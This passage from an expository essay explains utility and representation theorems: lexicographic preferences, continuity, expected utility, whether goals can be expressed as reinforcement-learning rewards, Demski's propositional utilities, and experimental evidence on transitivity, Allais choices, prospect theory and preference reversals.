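Counting can fail on an infinite list, because an option may have infinitely many others below it. Lecture notes from Columbia University instead number the options one at a time, giving each a number that puts it in the right place among those already numbered. Such a number always exists, because there is another number between any two different numbers. Every option gets its number after finitely many steps.

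### A ranking that has no utility function

This method requires listing the options, and some sets of options are too large for any list. Suppose a father ranks days by how much time he spends with his daughter, and uses reading time only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are likewise ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. The father's preferences are complete and transitive, but if time can vary continuously, no utility function represents them.

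1. Suppose there is such a function *u*. For any length of time *t*, the father prefers a day with *t* hours with his daughter and one hour of reading to a day with *t* hours with her and no reading. So *u*(*t*, 1) is larger than *u*(*t*, 0), and there is a gap between them on the number line.
2. The gaps for different lengths of time don't overlap. If *s* is longer than *t*, he prefers *s* hours with his daughter and no reading to *t* hours with her and an hour of reading. The whole gap for *s* therefore lies above the whole gap for *t*.
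3. Between any two different numbers there is a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. So we can choose a rational number *r*(*t*) inside each gap. For *s* longer than *t*, this gives

$$u(s,1) > r(s) > u(s,0) > u(t,1) > r(t) > u(t,0),$$

so different lengths of time always get different rational numbers.

4. There are not enough rational numbers for this. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that one can arrange all the rational numbers in a single endless list, but that no list contains every length of time between one hour and two. So *u* cannot exist.

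The father has clear preferences. Two numbers, hours with his daughter and hours of reading, describe them exactly, but combining the two into one number always loses part of the ranking.

The proof requires him to care about arbitrarily small differences in time. If he counts only whole minutes, multiplying the minutes with his daughter by 2,000 and adding the minutes of reading reproduces his ranking. A day has only 1,440 minutes, so no amount of reading can make up for one minute less with her. Since people can't perceive arbitrarily small differences, the proof seems to me weak evidence that any actual person's preferences have no utility function. It does show that completeness and transitivity don't always guarantee a utility function.

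The economist Gérard Debreu found a condition, called continuity, that rules out such cases. A preference is continuous if it doesn't reverse suddenly at the end of a gradual change. More exactly, if a sequence of options approaches *x*, and each of them is at least as good as *y*, then *x* must be at least as good as *y*. Likewise, if each of them is no better than *y*, then *x* must be no better than *y*. The father's preference isn't continuous. He would rather spend slightly more than two hours with his daughter and not read at all than spend exactly two hours with her and read for an hour. This stays true as the extra time shrinks, but when it reaches zero, his preference reverses.

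Debreu's theorem applies to options described by a finite number of quantities, such as amounts of different goods. A continuous utility function, one whose value never jumps as the quantities change gradually, can represent preferences over such options if and only if those preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.

The proof is simple if more of everything is always better. Suppose a shopper has a bundle of two loaves of bread and eight bottles of wine. We compare it with bundles that contain equal amounts of both goods, starting from nothing and slowly increasing. These start out worse than her bundle and end up better, so by continuity one of them is exactly as good. If that one is four loaves and four bottles, her bundle gets a utility of 4. Every other bundle gets its number in the same way.

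Preferences can have a utility function without being continuous. For example, a man might like drinking no wine best, but prefer more wine to less if he drinks any. A drop of wine is then nearly his worst option, even though it is almost the same amount as none. If he can't drink more than ten glasses, we can use the number of glasses as his utility and assign 11 to drinking none. This function ranks all his options correctly, even though it jumps at zero.

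### Choosing between gambles

None of these functions shows whether somebody would risk a good option for the chance of a better one. For that the numbers must be cardinal, which means that the relative sizes of the differences between them also matter. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 when preferences over gambles determine such numbers. Their theorem has four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles. The other two are:

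- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same other gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the chooser prefers.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but one gives an apple on heads and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the coin that gives an apple, because the coins differ only in which fruit she gets on heads. People often violate independence in experiments, but the condition is quite persuasive as advice.

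According to the theorem, preferences over gambles meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \dots + p_n u(x_n).$$

Suppose Ana would rather spend an evening working on a mathematical proof than going to a concert, and would rather go to the concert than for a walk. She is indifferent between the concert for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the proof and a 40 per cent chance of the walk. We can give the walk a utility of 0 and the proof a utility of 1. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Since the concert is as good to her as the gamble, its utility must also be 0.6.

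These numbers also predict her other choices. Suppose a friend offers to toss a fair coin, with a concert on heads and a walk on tails. Independence lets Ana replace the concert with the gamble she finds equally good, a 60 per cent chance of working on the proof and otherwise a walk. The coin toss then gives her a 30 per cent chance of working on the proof and otherwise a walk, so she should turn it down if she can have a 40 per cent chance of the proof instead. The expected utilities, 0.3 and 0.4, give the same answer. The proof of the theorem applies this replacement to every gamble, until each one offers some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst.

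We could equally give the walk, the concert and the proof utilities of 0, 60 and 100. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 30 and the 40 per cent chance of the proof has 40, so Ana's choice is the same. The numbers 20, 68 and 100 would also work. In general, we can multiply all the utilities by a positive number *a* and add any number *b*. This turns an expected utility of *E* into *aE* + *b*, so the same gamble still has the higher expected utility. According to the theorem's uniqueness clause, these are the only changes allowed. If we used 0, 36 and 100, for example, the three evenings would keep their ranking, but the numbers would wrongly imply that Ana would give up the concert for a 50 per cent chance of the proof.

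Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures differ in the same way, because people chose a different zero and a different size of degree for each scale. On all of Ana's permitted scales, the concert lies three-fifths of the way from the walk to the proof. But the claim that the proof is five-thirds as good as the concert is meaningless, because it is true when the walk, concert and proof are assigned 0, 60 and 100 and false when they are assigned 20, 68 and 100. The theorem also provides no common unit for comparing Ana's numbers with her friend's.

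Many economists have denied that 0.6 measures how much Ana would enjoy the concert. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that cardinal utility without risk was "a meaningless concept", and Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing it with von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers. *Expected utility* (2002) contrasts these remarks with a reply by Peter Wakker. Game theorists also treat the numbers as something players can exchange, and Wakker thinks this is as disputable as using the numbers for welfare or for choices without risk.

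Wakker's reply makes it harder to accept one of these uses while rejecting another, but it doesn't show that any of them is right. Ana's 0.6 could partly reflect caution. A bolder person who would enjoy each of the three evenings as much as Ana would might give up the concert for a 40 per cent chance of the proof, and the concert would then get 0.4. Treating the numbers as amounts of enjoyment or welfare therefore requires an additional argument.

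### What the theorem leaves open

The four conditions concern how preferences fit together and don't restrict what anyone prefers. Ana could put the walk first and the proof last. She could also rank outcomes by how well strangers fare, and maximise her utility by giving away all she owns. Gibbard's Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, could meet all four conditions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside which desires are appropriate. The theorem also doesn't require Ana to calculate anything, because it concerns the pattern of her choices, however she arrives at them.

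People can reasonably reject some of the conditions. They can doubt completeness when two options are very different in kind, and Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without it in 1962. Continuity also has a surprising consequence. Presumably you would rather have two pounds than one, and one pound than die. Continuity then implies that you would give up a certain pound for a gamble between two pounds and death, provided the chance of death was small enough. This may describe people quite well, even though it sounds absurd, since they cross busy roads to save a pound on their shopping.

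Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that if we drop continuity and keep the other axioms, a person's preferences correspond to an ordered list of utilities instead of a single number. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives such lists more simply. For example, someone might compare two gambles by the chance of survival, and consider money only if the chances are exactly equal. This accommodates people who insist that no sum is worth any risk to life. But almost any two things they could do tomorrow differ at least slightly in risk, so money would hardly ever affect their choices.

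Ana also knew the probabilities, but people choosing a career or a spouse don't. Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. He proved that if a person's preferences among actions with uncertain results meet a longer set of conditions, those preferences determine both her utilities and the probabilities she assigns to events. She can then count as maximising expected utility when she bets on the weather or an election, even if nobody has told her the odds.

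### Adding up rewards

People also have preferences about how events unfold over time. A reward function represents these by adding up rewards for the separate steps. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. AlphaZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi, received 0 for every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

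In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received step by step. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, give examples of what such a number can express, including trade-offs between several aims, different attitudes to risk, and vague goals for which people give a reward when they see something they like. They also propose a different hypothesis, that maximising reward in a rich enough world is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. This could be true even if the reward hypothesis were false. A squirrel might become intelligent by pursuing nuts, for example, even if some other goals can't be written as rewards.

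Two chapters of a book are enough to show a limit of the method. Suppose a publisher wants both chapters in French or both in English, and would prefer either of these to a book with one chapter in each language. She will pay the author a separate reward for each chapter. Let *a* be the reward for the first chapter and *b* the reward for the second, with F and E marking the language. The totals for the two matching books add up to

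$$(a_F + b_F) + (a_E + b_E),$$

and the totals for the two mixed books add up to

$$(a_F + b_E) + (a_E + b_F).$$

Both sums contain the same four rewards, so they are equal. But if each matching book scored higher than each mixed one, the matching books would have the larger sum. So no choice of rewards can give the publisher's ranking. For instance, if each French chapter earns a reward of 1 and each English chapter earns 0, the all-French book gets 2 and the mixed books get 1, but the all-English book gets 0. Making the second chapter's rewards count for less, say by halving them, doesn't help, because the same halved rewards would appear in both sums.

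The problem disappears if the second reward can depend on the first choice. The publisher can pay nothing for the first chapter, 1 for a second chapter in the same language, and 0 for a second chapter in the other language. Both matching books then score 1 and both mixed books score 0.

A theorem Debreu proved in 1960 shows why separate rewards fail. It covers preferences over options with at least three parts that matter. If those preferences are continuous and the ranking of each group of parts doesn't depend on the rest, they have a utility function that adds up a separate number for each part. The case with two chapters is even simpler, since the publisher's preferred language for the second chapter reverses when the language of the first changes.

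### Which goals fit the method?

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found that this kind of failure is fairly common. They studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. In their setup, Alice knows what she wants done and must write a Markov reward for Bob, a learner who will maximise it. She can express her task as a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each situation), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths that events could take. For each way of expressing a task, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

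One of their examples has the same structure as the publisher's problem. In another, a robot on a grid should choose a direction and always move that way. A Markov reward for moving east from a square must be the same whether the robot arrived by moving east or north, so no such reward makes the four straight-line policies better than all the others.

Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists and report when none does. They tested 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in each of many small artificial environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other, and less often when they only had to be better than the unacceptable ones and didn't also have to be equally good. Because the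 sets were random, the experiments show that failures aren't limited to specially constructed cases, but they can't show how often failures arise for goals that people have.

Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Designers may therefore need to know where an agent will act before they can express what they want as a reward.

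Bowling and colleagues started from preferences over histories, which are records of everything an agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. They added a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Under this condition, putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on *t*.

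One can define strength of preference using preferences alone, so this does not assume the numbers it is supposed to produce. A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D if a fair coin toss between A and D is as good as one between B and C.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a utility function with a Markov reward *r* such that

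$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where *t* · *h* is the history *h* with the step *t* in front. If γ is always 1, a history's utility is just the sum of its rewards. If γ is always 0.9, each reward counts for 10 per cent less than it would have one step earlier. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes nothing, but adding a constant to them is no longer harmless, since a longer history would collect the constant more often.

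The publisher's preferences break the added condition. She prefers the second chapter to be in the same language as the first, so her preference between French and English reverses when the first chapter's language changes. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove a preference, but it can't reverse it.

She does meet the first four conditions if she ranks gambles by their chance of producing a matching book. Bowling and colleagues show that for anyone who meets them, a reward that may depend on the past always works. Each step's reward is the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far:

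$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

These rewards, such as the reward of 1 for a matching second chapter, add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, because all the other terms cancel.

This keeps the reward hypothesis true but leaves it with little content, because the rewards repeat what the utility function already contains. It can also require a lot of memory. With two options at each step, there are over a billion possible histories after 30 steps. A reward for keeping promises might have to depend on every promise someone has made. Sometimes, though, adding one fact to the current situation is enough. If the author's situation includes the language of the first chapter, the publisher's reward doesn't need to depend on earlier history. Bowling and colleagues also allow the reward to come from a designer who observes more than the agent does, so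 the publisher could remember the language for the author.

### Goals that break other conditions

Some goals can't be expressed as rewards even when the agent has memory. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Their histories are identical, so they always earn the same reward, and Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between them. But most of us would rather have a friend who would never betray us than one who would but never gets the chance, and an account based only on what happens can't express that preference.

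Goals with a fixed limit raise a different problem. Suppose a delivery firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected number of accidents at or below one a year. A careful route earns 5 with no accidents, and a fast route earns 10 with two accidents. The firm chooses the careful route, because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose the firm will toss a fair coin and keep its vans in the garage all year if it lands tails. The expected number of accidents on the fast route falls to one, which is allowed, and its expected earnings are 5, compared with 2.5 for the careful route, so the firm now chooses the fast route.

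This violates independence, since mixing both routes with the same year in the garage reversed the firm's preference. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with an abstract example, and show that such goals can also violate continuity. This may not count against independence. When the coin lands heads, the fast route still causes as many accidents as before, so the firm has probably described its concern for safety badly. But a safety rule with a firm limit may still be easier to follow and enforce than a penalty for each accident.

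Another response is to use more than one number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of policies, provided each policy always chooses the same action in the same situation. The publisher could use two scores, one that gains a point for French in the first chapter and loses a point for French in the second, and another that does the opposite. Both totals are 0 for either matching book, but for a mixed book one total is 1 and the other is −1. If she accepts only books where neither total is negative, she gets exactly what she wants without any reward that depends on earlier chapters.

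Bowling and colleagues note that goals needing the additional scores violate at least one of the conditions for a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Whether this is a serious limitation depends on whether people have such values and would keep them on reflection. Sutton's hypothesis therefore holds only for goals that meet the five conditions, or for a larger class if rewards can depend on the past.

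### Utility without complete worlds

Utility functions and rewards both assign numbers to things that have already been described, such as evenings, bundles of goods or histories. How detailed must the descriptions be? An evening at a concert can be good or dull, and it might lead to a marriage or a broken leg. One answer is to assign utilities only to complete possible worlds, which include every such detail.

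Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues that a rational agent doesn't need the kind of utility function described by a view he calls reductive utility. Such a function gives a number to each possible world, meaning a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. On this view, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. But people cared about beauty long before they knew about particles, and they don't have to revise what they want whenever physicists revise their theories.

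Demski prefers an approach that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, which attaches utilities directly to propositions. A proposition is anything that could be true or false, such as "Ana goes to a concert". The main rule is that if A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each is:

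$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will go to a concert and a 10 per cent chance that she will go for a walk, and that otherwise she will stay at home. On her original scale, the utility of "Ana goes out" is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.4, or 0.45. She could divide "Ana goes to a concert" into good concerts and dull ones, whose average utility, weighted by probability, would have to be 0.6. She never has to reach a complete description of the world, and the theory doesn't assume that there is one. Her numbers only have to be consistent at whatever level of detail she considers.

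Demski's argument against computable utility uses a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A computer could look for the utility of a complete world by checking each day until it found one on which someone pressed the button. But if nobody ever does, the search would never end, because no finite number of days can rule out a later press.

An agent that evaluates propositions can manage with probabilities. Suppose it starts out giving 50 per cent to never pressing the button, 25 per cent to pressing it on the first day, 12.5 per cent to the second day, and so on. The expected utility is then 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability of a press at some later time falls to one in three, and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second such day, the figures are one in five and −6. The agent has a definite number to act on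 every day, though it can't inspect the endless future. (Since pressing the button at once is worth 10, it would do so immediately.)

A reviewer on LessWrong, where Demski's essay appeared, agreed that changing theories of physics are a problem for utilities on worlds, but found the proposed solution incomplete. Demski doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or exactly how it should revise their utilities as it learns. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate, and pointed out that using propositions doesn't always make the calculation possible. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on the day the program stops running, if it ever does. Although a computer can simulate each day, none can calculate the exact probability that the button ever goes down.

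Another reviewer liked the essay but couldn't recall why it mattered that the view Demski criticises makes utility computable. Demski answered that he had combined three separate points for illustration. Beliefs can be about propositions instead of complete worlds, utilities can be too, and utilities that no computer can calculate look less strange once utilities are about propositions. The example of the random program is a good objection to relying on the button, but it doesn't affect the points about propositions. Ana can know she would rather go to the concert than for a walk without having any view about how either evening would affect every particle in the universe.

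## Do people's choices satisfy the conditions?

The representation theorems describe what follows if someone's preferences are transitive, independent and so on. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people meet these conditions, mostly by offering them small gambles, and have found that many people violate at least one.

People's choices can break a condition for several reasons. Suppose Ana, who says she prefers concerts to walks, goes for a walk on the night of a concert. She may have misread the date, in which case her ranking is intact and a description of it should ignore the walk. She may have stable preferences that the usual formula can't express, and a different formula might fit them. Or she may have had no settled preference and gone for the walk because her friend mentioned it first, in which case she had no ranking for any formula to describe. Most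 disputes about the experiments are over which of these explanations is right.

### Preferences that go round in circles

A clear failure of transitivity would be the most serious, because no utility function can represent a cycle of preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce one. He reasoned that people may ignore differences that seem too small to matter. For example, an employer might hire the applicant with the higher intelligence score unless the two scores are within three points, and otherwise hire the more experienced one. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal score 120, 122 and 124 and have six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Cal because of their experience, but prefers Cal to Ann because a four-point difference is too large to ignore.

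Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each one after that raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances only as the shaded part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose answers showed signs of a cycle. These eight chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks.

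Six of the eight participants tended to choose the bigger prize between adjacent gambles and the better odds between gambles that were far apart. One of the six chose each gamble over the next at least 75 per cent of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15 per cent of the time. By Tversky's statistical tests, five of the eight violated transitivity significantly.

The participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. In a second experiment, which used imaginary college applicants instead of gambles, one student saw the record of his own cycles and said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when he heard the rule that would produce them, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

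Cycles don't require anyone to ignore information. Suppose a house buyer compares two houses *x* and *y* feature by feature, and prefers *x* if

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big) > 0,$$

where *u*ᵢ measures how good a house is on feature *i*, and φᵢ turns a difference on that feature into an advantage. If doubling a difference always doubles the advantage, the sum can be rearranged into a score for *x* minus a score for *y*, and the scores are a utility function. Tversky proved that with three or more features this is the only case in which such preferences are always transitive. A buyer who takes every feature into account, but for whom a large difference in price counts more than proportionally, will therefore go round in circles somewhere, though perhaps only among houses that nobody would offer him.

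### One ranking or several?

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that researchers have misread most of the evidence for cycles. In its example, a professor meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of three places, A, B or C, is nearest to her classroom that day. Her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Tversky's method defined a preference as what someone chooses more than half the time, so it would count her as intransitive even though her ranking is transitive every day.

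Their own test checks whether someone's choices could come from any mixture of transitive rankings. If they do, then for any three options

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1,$$

where each *P* is the proportion of times the person chooses one option over the other. Suppose another professor chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. Each preference fails on at most a tenth of occasions, so both hold at least 80 per cent of the time, and on those occasions a transitive person also prefers A to C. If he chose A over C only 70 per cent of the time, the left-hand side would be 1.1 and no mixture of rankings could explain his choices. For the first professor it is exactly 1, so she passes.

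Only one of Tversky's eight participants fails this test by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without selecting those who seemed prone to cycles. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two failed significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone should produce two or three failures. The test was fairly sensitive, since it rejected 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated data sets that no mixture of rankings would generate.

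This is good evidence that stable cycles are rare, even among gambles designed to produce them. But it doesn't show that each person has a single ranking. A student who passes may have had a different ranking on every trial, each with its own utility function. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models, in which utilities vary around fixed averages, couldn't describe the first professor. It implies that a person picks the option with the higher average utility more than half the time, and averages can't form a cycle.

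Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this approach with one that looks at patterns of choices and estimates how often people make errors. The test above uses only the proportions, so it can miss intransitive preferences. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. In each pair he chooses each option half the time, so he passes the test, although he never has a transitive ranking. A researcher would have to look at which choices he makes on the same day to detect this. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclical preferences might fit their data too, but they think an account that needs only transitive rankings would be hard for rival accounts to beat.

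The dispute isn't over. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and a colleague, 2024) compares two kinds of explanation for cycles, one in which people weigh every feature against the others and one in which they don't. For representing preferences, though, cycles are probably a smaller problem than rankings that change from one occasion to the next.

### The Allais choices

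The best-known violation of independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. It involves two choices between lotteries, each with 100 numbered tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A, a certain fortune, to B, but prefer D to C. No utility function fits both preferences. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

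$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(100) from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

If D has a higher expected utility than C, then subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides gives the same inequality in reverse. Caution can't explain the pattern, because the contradiction remains whatever utilities a cautious person assigns to the three prizes.

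The table shows why the common preferences may be a mistake. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to prefer one option to the other in either pair. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice under uncertainty also implies independence, reported in 1954 that he had felt the common preferences himself. After setting out the tickets in this way, he decided that his preference for D had been a failure to act on a ranking he already had, and he switched to C.

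In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky showed students written arguments for and against independence, and many kept the Allais choices after reading them. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which principles they wanted their choices to follow, then had them choose between gambles. If a choice conflicted with a principle, they could change either one. Many had selected the standard conditions and changed their choices to fit them. So the same pattern seems to be a mistake for some people and a considered preference for others, and a researcher can't tell which from the original choice.

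Someone who sticks with the Allais choices may also have a good reason. Drawing ticket 1 in lottery B means ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune, which may feel much worse than drawing it in D. If we count the regret as part of the outcome, the two zeros in the table are different outcomes, and the choices are consistent with expected utility. This seems a fair description of some people. But a theorist who may redescribe outcomes after every violation could reconcile any choices with independence.

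### A different formula

Daniel Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe choices like these. One of their questions had the same structure as Allais's, with smaller amounts of Israeli money. Of 72 people, 82 per cent preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400.

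Prospect theory changes expected utility in two ways. It values gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. It also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a gamble with a probability *p* of gaining *x*, a probability *q* of gaining a smaller amount *y*, and otherwise nothing has the value

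$$V = w(p)\,v(x) + \big[w(p+q) - w(p)\big]\,v(y),$$

where *v* gives the value of an amount and *w* turns a probability into a weight.

With the curves they estimated for typical participants, a probability of 99 per cent gets a weight of about 0.912, one of 34 per cent gets 0.339 and one of 33 per cent gets 0.334. Going from 100 to 99 per cent therefore lowers the weight by 0.088, while going from 34 to 33 per cent lowers it by only 0.005. These weights predict both common choices. If we set the value of 2,400 at 1, the value of 2,500 is about 1.037. The first gamble is worth 0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 1, or about 0.92, which is less than the 1 for a certain 2,400. In the second pair, the 33 per cent chance of 2,500 is worth about 0.346, which is more than the roughly 0.339 for the 34 per cent chance of 2,400.

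Prospect theory's formula gives every gamble a single number, so it still produces a complete and transitive ranking. If the theory is right about the Allais choices, people who make them have such a ranking, and only the expected-utility formula fails.

People's choices also depend on the reference point from which they measure gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both cases the safe option leaves a person with 1,500 and the risky one with either 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84 per cent of the first group chose the safe option and 69 per cent of the second group chose the risky one. Someone who would make both choices does not rank the options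 consistently by the final amounts of money, though she may consistently rank gains and losses as they are described to her.

These results have mostly replicated. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. With the countries pooled, the results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions and for twelve of the thirteen comparisons between pairs of questions. The preference for certainty behind the Allais choices appeared in every country. The weakest result was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk with gains but gamble to avoid losses, which appeared in 73 per cent of the tests across countries. About three-quarters of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

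Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the paired answers, and expected utility for only about 44 per cent. The comparison favours prospect theory a little, because any answers that fit expected utility also fit some version of prospect theory. A pair of questions like Allais's has four possible combinations of answers. Expected utility allows two of them and prospect theory allows three, so random answers would fit expected utility 50 per cent of the time and prospect theory 75 per cent. Prospect theory still does much better than chance, and expected utility does slightly worse.

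But a formula can fit a group's average choices without fitting each person's. Ruggeri and colleagues counted how many of each person's choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, and the most common number was five. An official who used the average curves to judge which risks a particular patient would accept could easily be wrong.

### Asking for a choice and asking for a price

A ranking should also stay the same however somebody asks about it. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that people's preferences often reverse when the question changes. A typical pair of bets from this research is:

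- **The safe bet** has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- **The long shot** has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

The safe bet and the long shot are both worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they chose the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer running the game.

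If a price is an amount of money that someone finds as good as the bet, these answers form a cycle. A woman who prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 finds the long shot as good as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the safe bet. By transitivity, she should prefer the long shot to the safe bet, but she chooses the safe bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake, and in 1979 they tried to make the reversals disappear. They listed possible explanations, including weak incentives, misunderstanding and participants' distrust of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule them out. The reversals persisted and were no rarer among participants who played for real money. Grether and Plott concluded that the results seemed to conflict with any theory on which people choose by maximising something.

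That conclusion was too strong, because the reversals could have had another source. In experiments with real payments, the stated price was part of a further gamble, so a person who broke independence might state a price that differed from the bet's worth to her. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this and other explanations. They asked participants to choose between each bet and a fixed sum between the two prices. Suppose the woman above has to choose between the long shot and $5. If she takes the long shot and also prefers $5 to the safe bet, her preferences form a real cycle. If she takes the $5, her price of $6 was too high. Only about a tenth of the reversals were real cycles, and in most of the others participants had overpriced the long shot.

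Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to what they call scale compatibility. When people have to answer in dollars, they give more weight to features that are also in dollars, such as a $16 prize. When they choose instead, they give more weight to the probability of winning. Tversky and colleagues found a similar reversal with sums of money paid at different times, which involved no risk.

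In a 1995 essay, Slovic drew the broader conclusion that people often construct a preference when they have to answer a question, from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than reporting one already stored in their minds. If so, the woman's price is as genuine as her choice, and a researcher who wants to know which of them shows what she really wants may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

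Later experiments with trading count partly against this. In 1990 Ruey-Ling Chu and Yun-Peng Chu traded with participants to exploit inconsistencies in their stated preferences. A trader can sell the long shot to the woman for $6, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy the safe bet back for $4. She ends with no bet and $2 less. After a few rounds, reversals became much rarer. In 2003 Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren reported that people in such a market corrected themselves mainly by lowering their price for the long shot, and mostly kept their choices. This suggests that the choices were closer to what they wanted and the prices were errors, though losing money may have taught them a preference they hadn't had before.

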